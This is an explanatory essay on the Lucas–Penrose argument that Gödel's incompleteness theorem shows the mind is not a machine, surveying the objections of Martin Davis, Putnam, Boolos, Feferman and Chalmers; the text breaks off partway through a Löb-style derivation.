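# Martin Davis and other logicians on the Lucas–Penrose argument

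## What is the Lucas–Penrose argument, and what does it need from Gödel's theorem?

Martin Davis (1928–2023) was an American logician and computer scientist. He studied under Emil Post in New York and took his doctorate under Alonzo Church at Princeton. With Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich, he settled Hilbert's tenth problem by proving that no algorithm can tell, for every Diophantine equation (a polynomial equation with integer coefficients), whether it has a solution in integers. *Martin Davis* (De Mol, Matiyasevich and colleagues, 2025) also describes two short papers, from 1990 and 1993, in which he rejected Roger Penrose's claim that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows the human mind cannot be a computer.

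Ernest Nagel and James Newman made a similar argument in 1956, and the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued the case at length in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961). Lucas held that Gödel's theorem proves mechanism false. Penrose, an Oxford mathematician and physicist, gave his own version in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and revised it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In their replies, Davis, Putnam, George Boolos, Solomon Feferman and David Chalmers all find the weak point in nearly the same place, though they disagree about much else, including whether the mind is a machine.

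Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, takes "mechanism" narrowly, as the thesis that a Turing machine could produce exactly the mathematics that an idealised human mind can produce. The thesis does not cover non-mathematical experiences such as falling in love, and the idealised mind is free of the limits of memory and lifespan that hold back actual mathematicians.

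### Formal systems and machines

A formal system F is a set of axioms and rules so exact that a computer can check any proof. F "proves" a sentence when a finite sequence of steps permitted by the rules leads from the axioms to that sentence. One example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard elementary axioms for the natural numbers. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is far stronger and suffices for nearly all ordinary mathematics.

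A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer running an algorithm. It follows a fixed, finite list of instructions as it moves along an unlimited tape one square at a time, reading and writing marks. Turing machines correspond to formal systems, because a programmer can set a machine to work through every possible proof in a system and print each theorem, and a logician can take the sentences a machine prints as the axioms of a system. A theorem about formal systems applies to machines only because of this correspondence.

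Three more terms are central to what follows. A system is *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction, and *sound* if it proves only true sentences. A *Π1 sentence* (read "pi-one") states that every natural number has some mechanically checkable property. "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" is a Π1 sentence. So is "this program never halts", because it means that, for every number n, the program is still running after n steps. A single counterexample refutes a Π1 sentence, and a machine that checks the numbers one at a time will eventually find a counterexample if there is one. If there is none, the search never ends, so it can't establish that the sentence is true.

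### The two incompleteness theorems

In 1931, Gödel published a way to assign a number to every formula and every proof, which turns statements about what F proves into statements about numbers. A machine can check whether a given number codes a proof in F of a given sentence. Using this, Gödel constructed a Π1 sentence G(F), now known as the Gödel sentence of F, which is equivalent to the statement that no number codes a proof of G(F) in F, and so in effect says that G(F) is unprovable in F.

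If F contains PA and is consistent, then F does not prove G(F). This is the half of the first incompleteness theorem that matters here. If F did prove G(F), some particular number would code the proof. Checking that it does takes only a finite calculation, and PA can reproduce any finite calculation, so F would also prove that a proof of G(F) exists. But that is the negation of G(F), so F would be inconsistent. G(F) expresses that F contains no proof of G(F), and a consistent F contains none, so G(F) is true if F is consistent.

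(Textbooks usually add that F does not prove the negation of G(F) either. That half needs a stronger assumption than consistency, and the Lucas–Penrose argument makes no use of it.)

The second theorem builds on the proof of the first. Let Con(F) be the Π1 sentence expressing that F is consistent, for instance by stating that no number codes a proof in F of 0 = 1. The first theorem's proof is elementary enough to write out inside PA, so PA proves "if Con(F), then G(F)". Since F contains PA, if F proved Con(F) it would also prove G(F), which a consistent F cannot do. So no consistent system containing PA proves its own consistency.

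G(F) also implies Con(F), because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including G(F). PA therefore proves that G(F) and Con(F) are equivalent. Anyone who has seen that G(F) is true has seen that F is consistent, and vice versa. A machine that prints the theorems of F will also print "if F is consistent, then G(F)". To do more than the machine here, a mathematician would have to see that F is consistent and so assert G(F) unconditionally.

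### Consistency is weaker than soundness

Every sound system is consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system need not be sound. The standard example is PA with the negation of Con(PA), the sentence "PA is inconsistent", added as an axiom. If this enlarged system were inconsistent, PA alone could refute the new axiom and so prove Con(PA), which the second theorem rules out as long as PA is consistent. The enlarged system is therefore consistent, yet it proves its new axiom, which falsely states that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. PA proves of each particular number that it codes no such proof, but it cannot prove the general statement that no number does, so adding the false axiom produces no contradiction.

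Feferman used this example in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, a 1995 review of *Shadows of the Mind*, to refute Penrose's claim that a consistent system always stays consistent when its own Gödel sentence is added as an axiom. The enlarged system, F, is consistent, so its Gödel sentence is true. But adding that sentence to F produces an inconsistent system, because the Gödel sentence implies that F is consistent, and hence that PA is, which an axiom of F denies. Feferman did not think that this error or the book's other technical slips undermined Penrose's main case by themselves.

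The falsehood in the example has the form "there is a number such that...". It could not have been a Π1 sentence, because any F containing PA is consistent if and only if it is sound for Π1 sentences, an observation that Feferman credits to Hilbert. Suppose a consistent F proved that every number has some checkable property, but some number n lacked it. A finite calculation would show that n lacks the property, and F can reproduce that calculation, so F would also prove that n lacks it. F would then be inconsistent, contrary to the assumption. Conversely, an inconsistent F proves everything, including false Π1 sentences.

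The whole dispute depends on this equivalence. Knowing that F is consistent is enough to trust G(F), even if one does not know whether F is right about sets, infinity, or all of arithmetic. Penrose (1996), replying to his reviewers, agreed that his Gödelian arguments require only soundness for Π1 sentences, although *Shadows of the Mind* had moved between that sense of "soundness" and a much broader one. Lucas was similarly imprecise. He wrote that a consistent system can prove only truths, which the example above refutes, and some pages later he described a system like the one in that example, with ordinary axioms plus a negated Gödel sentence, as consistent but unsound. The mistake does not affect his argument, because the sentence he cares about is Π1.

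### Lucas's argument of 1961

Lucas takes a machine to have a definite number of kinds of operation and of initial assumptions. It may contain a randomising device, as long as the device chooses only among permitted operations. If we write the operations as rules and the assumptions as axioms, whatever the machine can produce as true is a theorem of a formal system.

1. If a machine models a person's mind, its arithmetical output is the set of theorems of some formal system F that contains simple arithmetic.
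2. If F is consistent, F does not prove G(F), so the machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
3. If F is consistent, G(F) is true, and any rational person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this is so.
4. *We can see that F is consistent.* (The marked premise.)
5. So the person can see that G(F) is true, and the machine cannot produce it.
6. So the machine is not an adequate model of that person's mind. The same reasoning applies to every other machine, and mechanism is false.

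The last step depends on the mechanist moving first. Lucas compares the debate to a game in which the mechanist specifies a machine and Lucas answers with its Gödel sentence. If the mechanist adds that sentence as an axiom, the improved machine has a new Gödel sentence. The mechanist may even build in a routine that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever, but the routine follows a finite rule, so the result is still a formal system with a Gödel sentence it cannot prove.

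Alan Turing had already remarked that nobody can beat all machines at once in this way. Lucas replied that he only needed to show that the mind differs from each machine in turn. He compared this to the natural numbers, where every number has a larger one but no number is larger than all of them.

Lucas knew that premise 4 depends on consistency. To call G(F) true outright, he wrote, one has to be able to say that the system is consistent, and "there is no absolute proof of this". His main defence is that an inconsistent system proves everything, whereas people are selective about what they assert. People do contradict themselves, but he compares these lapses to the occasional malfunctions of a machine, since people withdraw a contradiction once they notice it. He adds that the second theorem rules out only a proof of consistency inside the system, not informal arguments from outside it.

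In *The Gödelian Argument*, the text of a 1996 talk, Lucas (2003) recasts the premise as a question to the mechanist, asking whether the machine can prove its own Gödel sentence. If the mechanist answers yes, the machine is inconsistent and would prove that 2 and 2 make 5, so nobody need take it seriously as a model of a mind. If the mechanist answers no, there is at least one sentence the machine does not prove, so it is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true. In this version, the assurance of consistency comes from the mechanist's own answer.

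### Penrose's version of 1989

Penrose thought that Lucas's argument was incomplete. Penrose (1990) summarized *The Emperor's New Mind* in an issue of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that also carried Davis's first commentary. In the summary, he pointed out that a mathematician who was running some algorithm couldn't know which one it was, let alone be convinced that it was valid, so no contradiction follows yet. He therefore applied the argument to the methods that mathematicians share instead of to an individual mathematician.

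1. Suppose that mathematicians judge mathematical truth by following algorithms.
2. An error-free argument that convinces one mathematician will convince any other who fully grasps it. Their various algorithms are therefore equivalent to a single shared formal system F.
3. If mathematicians could know that F was the system they use to decide truth, they would also know that G(F) is true. But F does not prove G(F), so they cannot know this about F.
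4. F must then be so complicated or obscure that its validity can never be known to us.
5. *But mathematics is built up from simple and obvious steps, and we can, at least in principle, see that each one is valid. So we can see that F is valid, and therefore consistent.* (The marked premise again.)
6. Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

Lucas defended the premise by appealing to the kind of being a person is. Penrose instead appeals to the nature of mathematics, in which nobody has to "bow down to the authority" of rules they could never understand. He thought the result was as blatant a reductio ad absurdum as anyone could hope for, "short of an actual mathematical proof".

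Lucas also describes his own argument as a schema for refuting claims one at a time, each about one reasonably numerate person, and Penrose's as a direct argument about the entire community of mathematicians. Koellner nevertheless treats both as versions of a single inference: if we can know that everything F proves is true, then F does not capture everything we can prove. That conditional is provable once the assumptions about knowledge and proof are spelled out. Adding the marked premise would turn it into a refutation of mechanism.

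### What *Shadows of the Mind* changed

In the 1994 book, Penrose argues directly about Turing machines. He numbers all the machines and writes C_q(n) for the computation that machine q performs on input n. He then considers any procedure A that takes a pair (q, n) and is sound, meaning that A halts only if C_q(n) never halts.

When A is given the same number twice, the computation A(n, n) depends only on n, so some machine in the list, say machine k, performs it. This means that C_k(n) is the same computation as A(n, n) for every n, and in particular that C_k(k) is the same computation as A(k, k). If A(k, k) halted, the soundness of A would imply that C_k(k) never halts, which is a contradiction because the two are the same computation. Anyone who knows that A is sound can therefore conclude that C_k(k) never halts, but A cannot establish this because it never halts on (k, k).

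From this Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" algorithm, one that they can know to be sound, to ascertain mathematical truth. This wording is more guarded than in 1989. The marked premise, previously a step towards the conclusion, is now part of it as the word "knowably", so the argument as stated does not rule out an algorithm whose soundness nobody could ever know. Penrose observed that none of the nine reviewers he was answering had disputed the conclusion in this form.

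Penrose tries to answer this objection in much of the rest of the book's first part, where he tries to show that an unknowable algorithm would be implausible. He also gives a second argument there, which starts from a mathematician who merely supposes "I am F". Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found the second argument much more interesting than the first and noted that most readers had overlooked it.

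## What did Davis object to, and which other logicians made the same point?

A year before Lucas published his argument, Hilary Putnam attacked the premise that we can see F to be consistent. In "Minds and Machines" (1960), he called Nagel and Newman's version of the argument a misapplication of Gödel's theorem. Suppose that a Turing machine T can prove exactly the mathematical statements that a certain person can prove. Given a description of T, the person can write down its Gödel sentence and prove that *if T is consistent, the sentence is true*. But T can prove this conditional too, because the proof needs only PA. If T is consistent, it cannot prove the Gödel sentence itself. Putnam pointed out that the person can't either, unless the person can prove that T is consistent, which is unlikely if T is very complicated.

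Putnam made this point in about a paragraph and did not discuss how anyone comes to believe that a system is consistent. Davis and Boolos said more about that when they answered Penrose thirty years later.

### An equation that takes no insight to write down

*Is Mathematical Insight Algorithmic?* (Davis 1990) is one of thirty-seven commentaries published with Penrose's 1990 summary of *The Emperor's New Mind*. It begins with first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "implies", "all" and "there exists". Logicians can define what follows from a set of axioms in two ways. A sentence follows if it is true under every interpretation that makes the axioms true, or if it can be derived from them in finitely many steps by fixed rules for manipulating symbols. Gödel proved in his 1929 dissertation that the two definitions agree, so whatever follows from the axioms has a proof that a computer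 can check.

Davis uses this to explain why mathematicians agree so easily about proofs, which Penrose had found significant. They agree because they share the axioms and checking a proof is mechanical. Their agreement is not evidence of any special faculty for seeing truth, and it does not explain why they accept the axioms.

He then restates the incompleteness theorem in terms of Diophantine equations. There is an algorithm that takes any consistent set of axioms and prints a polynomial equation P = 0 that has no integer solutions, although nobody can deduce this from the axioms. (The axioms must be finite in number, or an algorithm must be able to list them.)

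The solution of Hilbert's tenth problem gives one way to construct such an equation. It shows how to turn any computer program into a polynomial equation that has an integer solution if and only if the program halts. A program can work through every proof from the given axioms and halt if it reaches a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, this program runs forever and its equation has no solution. But if the axioms also include PA, they cannot prove that the equation has no solution, because that would amount to proving their own consistency.

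The Π1 sentence "P = 0 has no integer solutions" serves here as the Gödel sentence. A computer can print the equation, so producing it takes no insight. The computer doesn't have to check that the axioms are consistent. If they are inconsistent, it still prints an equation, but that equation has a solution. Davis concludes that any insight involved lies in becoming convinced that the axioms are consistent, since otherwise we have no reason to believe that the equation has no solution.

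Davis writes that "things are quite murky" on that matter. Gottlob Frege, Haskell Curry, Alonzo Church, W. V. Quine and J. B. Rosser all proposed serious systems of logic that turned out to be inconsistent, and insight did not help them. Church was Davis's doctoral supervisor, and Davis had just used Rosser's strengthening of Gödel's theorem. Davis thinks that new axioms are as problematic as new theories in physics, and that mathematicians come to accept them on similar grounds.

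How confident we can be that the equation has no solution depends on the axioms:

- **PA.** Mathematicians can prove that PA is consistent by unproblematic methods, although those methods have to go beyond PA itself. We can be confident that the equation for PA has no solutions.
- **ZFC.** Most mathematicians would accept that the equation for ZFC has no solutions, but hardly because of a sudden insight. Their confidence in ZFC grew slowly over almost a century.
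- **ZFC with stronger axioms.** Some logicians have proposed adding axioms that assert the existence of very large infinite sets, for example. Most experts would be very cautious about saying that the resulting equation has no solutions.

Penrose's argument requires a single act of insight that works for any system mathematicians might be using. Davis thinks mathematicians instead rely on a mixture of proof, long experience and guesswork, which is less reliable for stronger systems. He does not claim that this process is algorithmic. He says people can reasonably disagree about that, but Gödel's theorem has "nothing decisive to contribute to the discussion".

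### Boolos on whether we know that ZF is consistent

In *On "Seeing" the Truth of the Gödel Sentence*, Boolos (1990) argued that we cannot, in any sense of the word, "see" that ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) is consistent. He granted, for the sake of argument, that we can see that PA proves no falsehoods, and so that its Gödel sentence is true. But PA covers only a fragment of mathematical reasoning, whereas ZF can represent almost all of mathematics.

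Boolos tells what he calls a true story about two distinguished set theorists, J and M. J sent M a purported proof of a contradiction from ZF together with the axiom that a measurable cardinal exists (a kind of infinity so large that ZF cannot prove there is one). M, who was fond of this system, read the manuscript and found the mistake on about page 39. Boolos allows that M may have been reasonably confident of finding a mistake when he started reading, but M did not yet *know* that there was one. Boolos then asks how we know that nobody will derive a contradiction from ZF, as M feared J had done from the stronger system.

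His other example is Frege in May 1902, a month before Bertrand Russell wrote to him to show that the system of Frege's *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* led to a contradiction. Boolos suggests that we don't know that our position with ZF is any better, and that a million-page derivation of 0 = 1 might turn up in two hundred years. We can see only that if ZF is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, which is the same conditional that Putnam had isolated.

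Boolos also rejected Penrose's claim that mathematics is built up from simple and obvious steps. None of the axioms of set theory, he wrote, forces itself on us the way "x + 0 = x" does. Many people find the "impredicative" axioms of analysis neither simple nor obvious. These axioms define a set of numbers by referring to all such sets, including the one being defined. He also argued that when mathematicians quickly convince one another of a new result, they may be seeing only that it follows from the rest of accepted mathematics, not that it is true.

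Davis sounds more generous about ZFC than Boolos does about ZF because Davis was describing what mathematicians accept, while Boolos was asking whether they know it. Davis himself was reluctant to speak of knowledge even for PA, which Boolos had been willing to grant. In *Pragmatic Platonism*, a 2012 essay that De Mol and colleagues quote, Davis wrote that he would be very sceptical of a proof that PA is inconsistent, but would not say he knew that the proof must be wrong.

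Neither view supports the Lucas–Penrose argument. If we trust ZFC because a century of use has turned up no contradiction, our evidence is inductive, and Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a machine from weighing such evidence.

Penrose replied that mathematicians do make mistakes, but that the community as a whole makes extraordinarily few. He added in 1996 that errors like Frege's are correctable, and that Frege's system had a large positive influence. Both points are fair, but the argument is about what we can know now, and neither point shows that Frege could have known in May 1902 that his system was inconsistent.

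### Penrose's reply of 1990

Penrose thought his critics had missed the point, and blamed himself for not explaining it clearly. His claim, he wrote, was that the step from F to G(F) is as good as any other way of getting new truths from old, not that we can see the truth of G(F) for any particular system. Anyone who accepts F as sound has to accept G(F) too, yet this step is not among the rules of F. He could not understand how Boolos and Davis, whom he took for formalists, could find arguments inside F more acceptable than the argument from F to G(F). He pointed out that to trust the results of F's rules, he would already have to believe that F was sound, which is more than he needs to believe to get G(F).

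A mathematician who will assert every Π1 sentence that ZF proves is already relying on the consistency of ZF, so accepting G(ZF) adds no further risk. But "if we accept F, we must accept G(F)" is again a conditional, and it separates people from machines only if a machine cannot apply it.

Chalmers (1990), in *Computing the Thinkable*, argued that a machine can "see" that Gödel sentences are true. We see this, he wrote, simply because we have a built-in faith that our mathematical systems are consistent, and in principle it would not be difficult to build the same faith into a machine. For example, a programmer could give a machine the axioms of ZF and an instruction to assert that ZF is consistent. The machine would then print G(ZF), with grounds no worse than those of a mathematician who takes the consistency of ZF on trust.

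The enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence that it cannot print, as in Lucas's game with the mechanist. Penrose used this point to answer critics who thought a machine could carry out the whole procedure. His example was F*, the system F with an added rule that makes the Gödel sentence of any finite set of theorems a theorem. F* cannot prove G(F*), but we can see that G(F*) is true if we can see that F is sound. Penrose called the insight "a very slippery character" and wrote that an algorithm always misses some of it.

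Penrose also replied directly to Davis's algorithm, arguing that somebody had to understand that the equation encodes the consistency of the axioms. He noted that Davis was partly responsible for the ingenious work behind this. A programmer could write many similar procedures that are unsound, and Penrose thought that telling which ones are sound takes non-algorithmic insight. People may have discovered the algorithm through such insight, but its correctness is now a theorem of PA, so a machine that prints the theorems of PA will print that one too.

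### Can people keep going where machines have to stop?

Penrose's reply about F* suggests that people can always take one more step. Chalmers had anticipated this in his commentary. Suppose we start with PA, add its Gödel sentence, then add the Gödel sentence of the result, and so on forever. We can then combine all these additions into one system, which has its own Gödel sentence, and start again. Mathematicians label the stages with ordinals, numbers that continue past infinity. To continue, we need a name for each new ordinal, and Church and Stephen Kleene showed that no algorithm can supply names for all the ordinals that have them. Chalmers answered that this limits people in practice as much as it limits machines, because we are finite too.

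Feferman, who had done much of the later work on this, set out the results in his 1995 review. Turing proved in 1939 that if we start from PA and keep adding consistency statements in this way, every true Π1 sentence appears at some stage. *Shadows of the Mind* had credited this result to Feferman. In 1962, Feferman proved that Turing's method misses some true sentences at the next level of complexity, which have the form "for every number there is another such that...". He also proved that adding a stronger kind of statement, a uniform reflection principle, captures every true sentence of arithmetic.

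In these results, repeating Gödel's step often enough leads to every Π1 truth, but the route depends on choosing the right names for the ordinals. Feferman agreed with Penrose that no algorithm can lay out the process in advance for all of them. A person who could always choose correctly would surpass every machine, which would support Penrose, but nobody has shown that people can do this.

Chalmers also objected to Penrose's supposition that all mathematicians share a single algorithm. In the more abstract parts of set theory, mathematicians disagree about what is true. Some "see" that the axiom of choice is true and others that it is false, and the continuum hypothesis (about the number of real numbers) and the axiom of constructibility (which admits only sets built in a certain definable way) are even more controversial. A shared algorithm would therefore be fuzzy, and Chalmers wrote that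 "a fuzzy algorithm cannot be Gödelized".

Penrose replied that he could avoid most of these controversies by considering only Π1 sentences. This restriction works for all three of Chalmers's examples, because work by Gödel and Paul Cohen implies that adding any of these principles to ZF, or adding its negation, proves nothing new about the natural numbers. The restriction doesn't work for the strong axioms at the top of Davis's scale, which do prove new Π1 sentences, including the consistency of ZFC. Mathematicians who disagree about whether to accept those axioms may therefore also disagree about which Π1 sentences they have established.

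### The exchange of 1993

Davis returned to the subject in *How Subtle Is Gödel's Theorem? More on Roger Penrose* (1993), a two-page commentary in the same journal. De Mol and colleagues credit both this paper and the 1990 one with clear technical arguments. In the 1993 paper, Davis also complained of Penrose's "slapdash scholarship", a phrase Feferman repeated two years later.

That year's commentators shared a reference list, which also accompanies Wilson (1993), in *Quantum Theory and Consciousness*. The entries with Davis's initials include Boolos's commentary, Turing's 1939 paper and Feferman's history of the work that followed from it. Davis was probably addressing Penrose's claim that nobody can automate Gödel's step, since the papers by Turing and Feferman bear on that claim. He also quoted Gödel from Rudy Rucker's *Infinity and the Mind*, which Penrose had cited in 1990 when claiming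 that Gödel himself appreciated the argument. The journal added in a *Corrigendum* (1994) that Rucker had taken the quotation from Hao Wang.

Penrose replied in the same issue with *An Emperor Still without Mind* (1993), and at much greater length the next year in *Shadows of the Mind*. The book answers twenty numbered queries about the basic argument. Penrose later said that many of them came from objections to *The Emperor's New Mind*, particularly those in the 1990 commentaries.

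### Feferman's corrections, and another route to consistency

Penrose's critics maintained that his Gödel sentence depended on the consistency of F, but in 1990 he told them that it depended on F's ω-consistency (omega-consistency). A system is ω-consistent if it never proves that some number has a property while also proving, for each number separately, that the number lacks it. PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent but not ω-consistent.

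Penrose made the same mistake in *Shadows of the Mind*. His argument needed a Π1 sentence, but he used Ω(F), which asserts that F is ω-consistent. Feferman pointed out that Ω(F) has a more complicated form than a Π1 sentence ("for every x there is a y such that for every z..."). He called ω-consistency a red herring, because it matters only for the half of Gödel's first theorem that the argument does not use. He also found that Penrose had credited Rosser with what is really Gödel's second theorem, and thought that errors like these should give readers pause, given how much weight Penrose put on the theorem.

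Penrose accepted the corrections. He had mistakenly believed that Gödel's original sentence was equivalent to the ω-consistency of F, and in later printings he replaced Ω(F) with G(F). He answered the charge of slapdash scholarship by explaining that he usually picks up a few key points from other people's work, thinks mostly on his own, and returns to the literature late. He said that his mistakes therefore come from second-hand reports and not from his own reasoning. He regretted that Feferman had not examined the new arguments in the book's third chapter. The corrections make Penrose's task slightly easier, because consistency is a weaker condition than ω-consistency, so a mathematician has to know less.

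Feferman disagreed more seriously with Penrose about how we come to know that a system is consistent. Penrose gave a Platonist answer, that we understand what objects the system describes and see that its axioms are true of them and that its rules preserve truth. He thought we could do this for systems from PA up to ZF and beyond. Feferman replied that a mathematician can use proof theory, the mathematical study of proofs, to come to accept G(F) without any such view of what F describes.

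David Hilbert had hoped to prove strong systems consistent by very elementary methods, and the second incompleteness theorem ended that hope in its original form. But proof theorists can often show that one system, F, is consistent if another system, F′, is. This is progress whenever we have better reasons to accept F′ than F. In this way they have reduced various systems that assert that objects exist without constructing them to systems that do construct them. They have also reduced some systems of analysis with impredicative axioms, the kind that Boolos found less than obvious, to systems without such axioms. Feferman wrote that most everyday mathematics fits into relatively weak systems of this sort, and that all the mathematics used in science appears to fit into a system that proof theorists can reduce to PA.

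If he was right, most working mathematics would survive the discovery of a contradiction in ZF. But a reduction is a proof that a computer can check, and we still have to decide whether to trust F′. So proof theory gives us good reasons to believe many systems are consistent without giving us an ability that machines lack.

These methods have not established the consistency of full ZF, and Feferman doubted that Platonism could do so either. He thought it highly problematic to assume that there is a definite totality of all sets of natural numbers, let alone of the larger sets in ZF. He pointed out that Gödel, whom Penrose rightly counted among the leading Platonists, had once had similar doubts. In a 1933 lecture, Gödel said that the axioms of set theory, taken as meaningful statements, presuppose a kind of Platonism that "does not even produce the conviction that they are consistent".

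## Could a mind be a sound formal system without being able to know it?

Even if Davis and Boolos were right to doubt that we can see the consistency of strong systems, our mathematical reasoning might still follow a sound formal system F. We would be reliable machines without being able to tell that we were reliable. Gödel thought that nobody had ruled this out. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, quotes a summary that Gödel gave to Hao Wang in 1972. Gödel allows that a theorem-proving machine equivalent to mathematical intuition may exist, and that we might even discover it empirically, but says we could not prove that it was equivalent or that it gave only correct theorems about numbers.

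Penrose (1996) agreed that such a machine was logically possible. In *Shadows of the Mind* he had tried to show that it was too far-fetched to believe in.

### Would the rules have to be obvious?

Penrose claimed in 1989 that we can see each step of mathematics to be valid, and in 1994 he defended the claim by considering the axioms and rules of F. If F captures the mathematics that people can establish, then people can establish its axioms, so we can see that each axiom is true. If we could not see that a rule was valid, it would look dubious to us and yet lead, "somewhat miraculously", only to results that we could justify. Penrose found this implausible.

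In his 1995 review, *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose*, Putnam asked readers to imagine a program as long as the New York telephone book. People could write it down but might not understand it well enough to say whether it printed only correct proofs. Even if we knew that each rule a mathematician consciously relies on is sound, and the program generated exactly those rules, we might not be able to tell that it did.

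Penrose had considered programs simple enough to understand fully and programs too complex for anyone to write down. Putnam's example, a program as long as a telephone book, is neither. Penrose replied in a letter to the *New York Times* that it belonged with the programs too complex to write down, but Putnam pointed out that Penrose's book explicitly limits that case to programs whose description is beyond human capability. Turning the program into a formal system doesn't help either. The system could have the rule "run this program, and write down as a theorem any sentence it prints", but if the program is too long to understand, it is no surprise that we can't see whether the rule is valid.

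Chalmers made a similar objection using a simulation of a whole human brain. The simulation would take in a statement, compute for a while and answer yes or no, and it would not divide into axioms and rules. As with any machine, some formal system yields the same results, but its rules may be about as complicated as the simulation. Chalmers accepted that we can see the soundness of the methods we use in everyday mathematics. We might need opaque rules only when we keep adding Gödel sentences through larger and larger ordinals, and he thought Penrose's argument gets its force there.

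Penrose replied that nobody has a good reason to expect such a system to exist unless they already believe the mind is computational. He also doubted that evolution could have produced it, because the system would have to answer questions that go beyond ZF, and this ability would not have helped our remote ancestors survive. He thought natural selection could instead have favoured a general capacity for understanding, which he took to be non-computational. But a general capacity to learn and reason might itself be computational, and people could later have applied it to set theory. Since Penrose was trying to rule the system out, his critics only had to show that he had not done so.

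If we learned by examining our brains that F captured our reasoning, and we also knew that we were sound, we could infer that F is sound. Chalmers saw no contradiction in this. Gödel's theorem limits what F can prove from its own axioms, but a brain scan would give us an extra premise, which F could use to prove G(F). A contradiction would arise only if we could discover that we are F without outside evidence, and Chalmers thought we certainly could not do that by introspection.

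### What if mathematicians make mistakes?

Actual mathematicians contradict themselves, especially if we imagine them proving theorems forever, so Putnam suggested that the question of proving their whole output consistent may not arise. Penrose had written that mathematicians correct their errors when they reflect. Putnam agreed, but pointed out that a program simulating such people must also be able to revise its conclusions, and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to programs of that kind.

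Suppose an ordinary computer prints the sentence "this program never halts" about every program, while also running all the programs a few steps at a time. Whenever a program halts, the computer withdraws the sentence about it. The sentences it never withdraws are exactly the true ones. For every consistent formal system, they include the sentence that a search for a contradiction in that system never halts, which is equivalent to the system's Gödel sentence. No sound formal system proves all of these sentences, yet the computer prints them all and never withdraws them. But nobody watching can tell which of the remaining sentences will last.

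Penrose answered that he was concerned with what people can perceive in principle. He asked how mathematicians could measure their errors against an impersonal standard if they were computational and the standard was not. The program that withdraws its mistakes suggests part of an answer, because it approaches a standard that no formal system captures. Penrose also warned that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, all of science would fail too. Putnam's objection does not require such unsoundness, since it concerns mathematicians who make mistakes and then correct them.

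Putnam had a further objection to the appeal to an ideal. He argued that finding the program an actual mathematician's brain runs would be a great feat, but that finding a program for an ideal mathematician is a different task, because it concerns the norms of mathematics. If no program captures those norms, that is hardly a problem for physics, so it does not support Penrose's conclusion that the brain requires a new physics.

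Chalmers granted that we are sound and looked for a deeper flaw in Penrose's argument than its neglect of human error. He had some sympathy with the idea that people have a sound underlying competence, even if their performance sometimes falls short of it. He also thought that a mechanist who relied only on error would have to accept that no sound formal system could match our competence in arithmetic, and that we can see the truth of Gödel sentences only because we are unsound. Chalmers found this implausible.

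Krajewski notes that a supporter of Lucas could try to exploit this disagreement, because some critics assume that we are consistent and others allow that we are not. But the critics don't have to settle the matter, because Lucas's argument fails either way. If we are consistent machines, we may be unable to know it, and if we are inconsistent machines, Gödel's theorem does not stop us from asserting our own Gödel sentence.

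### "I am F"

Penrose had always found the simple argument sufficient. He had held a view close to strong AI until he heard Gödel's theorem explained in a Cambridge logic course in 1952–53. He wrote the more complicated arguments in *Shadows of the Mind* for people who think mathematicians unconsciously follow an unfathomable algorithm.

One of these arguments concerns robots that do mathematics. A robot's finished program might be too complicated to understand, but its builders would know the procedures that produced it, such as the training of neural networks in simulated environments. Penrose argued that one could use these procedures to construct the formal system behind the robot's mathematics. This would give us a description of F. Putnam had already allowed that we might have such a description, and it would not show that F is sound.

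In his second argument, Penrose tries to establish F's soundness without inspecting F. Here "I am F" is short for "F captures all the methods of mathematical proof that are in principle available to humans".

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. *My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.*
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom. On the supposition, this axiom is true, and adding a true axiom to a sound system gives another sound system. So F′ is sound.
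4. G(F′) is therefore true, and F′ does not prove it.
5. I have now established that *if I am F, then G(F′) is true*. I did not need to know whether I am F.
6. If I am F, then F proves whatever I can establish, including this conditional. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ proves G(F′).
7. This contradicts step 4, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

The telephone book is no obstacle here, because the soundness of F follows from the supposition that I am F. Chalmers thought the argument avoided the obvious flaws in Lucas's argument and in Penrose's earlier ones. He took it to show that I could never *know* that I am F. That would already threaten AI, because we could not discover empirically which system we are. Penrose replied that the argument needs only the supposition that I am F, not the supposition that I know it. He therefore concluded, more strongly,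 that we are not identical to any system we could know about, whether or not we would come to believe we were that system.

### McCullough's contradiction

Chalmers decided that the weak point was step 2, which assumes that we know we are sound. He gave a derivation in which a version of this assumption leads to a contradiction even without assuming "I am F", although it seems much more modest than claiming to see that some enormous system is sound. Daryl McCullough suggested the derivation, which is adapted from a result of the logician Martin Löb.

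Let B(A) mean that a reasoner, either a person or a machine, believes the sentence A. The reasoner knows at least Peano arithmetic (PA). The derivation uses four assumptions about what the reasoner can assert with complete certainty.

1. If the reasoner can assert A, the reasoner can also assert B(A).
2. The reasoner can assert that if B(A) and B(A implies C), then B(C).
3. The reasoner can assert that if B(A), then B(B(A)).
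4. The reasoner can assert "not B(false)", which means "I do not believe a contradiction".

We can use Gödel's method to construct a sentence G that is equivalent to "not B(G)", so G in effect means "I do not believe G". The reasoner can then assert each of the following.

5. G if and only if not B(G). *(PA proves this.)*
6. If B(G), then B(not B(G)). *(From 5, 1 and 2.)*
7. If B(G), then B(B(G)). *(From 3.)*
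8. If B(G), then B(false). *(From 6, 7 and 2, because the reasoner would believe both B(G) and its negation.)*
9. If B(false), then B(G). *(From 2, because a contradiction implies everything.)*
10. G if and only if not B(false). *(From 5, 8 and 9.)*
11. B(G). *(The reasoner can assert "not B(false)" by 4, so can assert G by 10, and B(G) by 1.)*
12. B(false). *(From 8 and 11. The printed version cites the wrong lines here.)*

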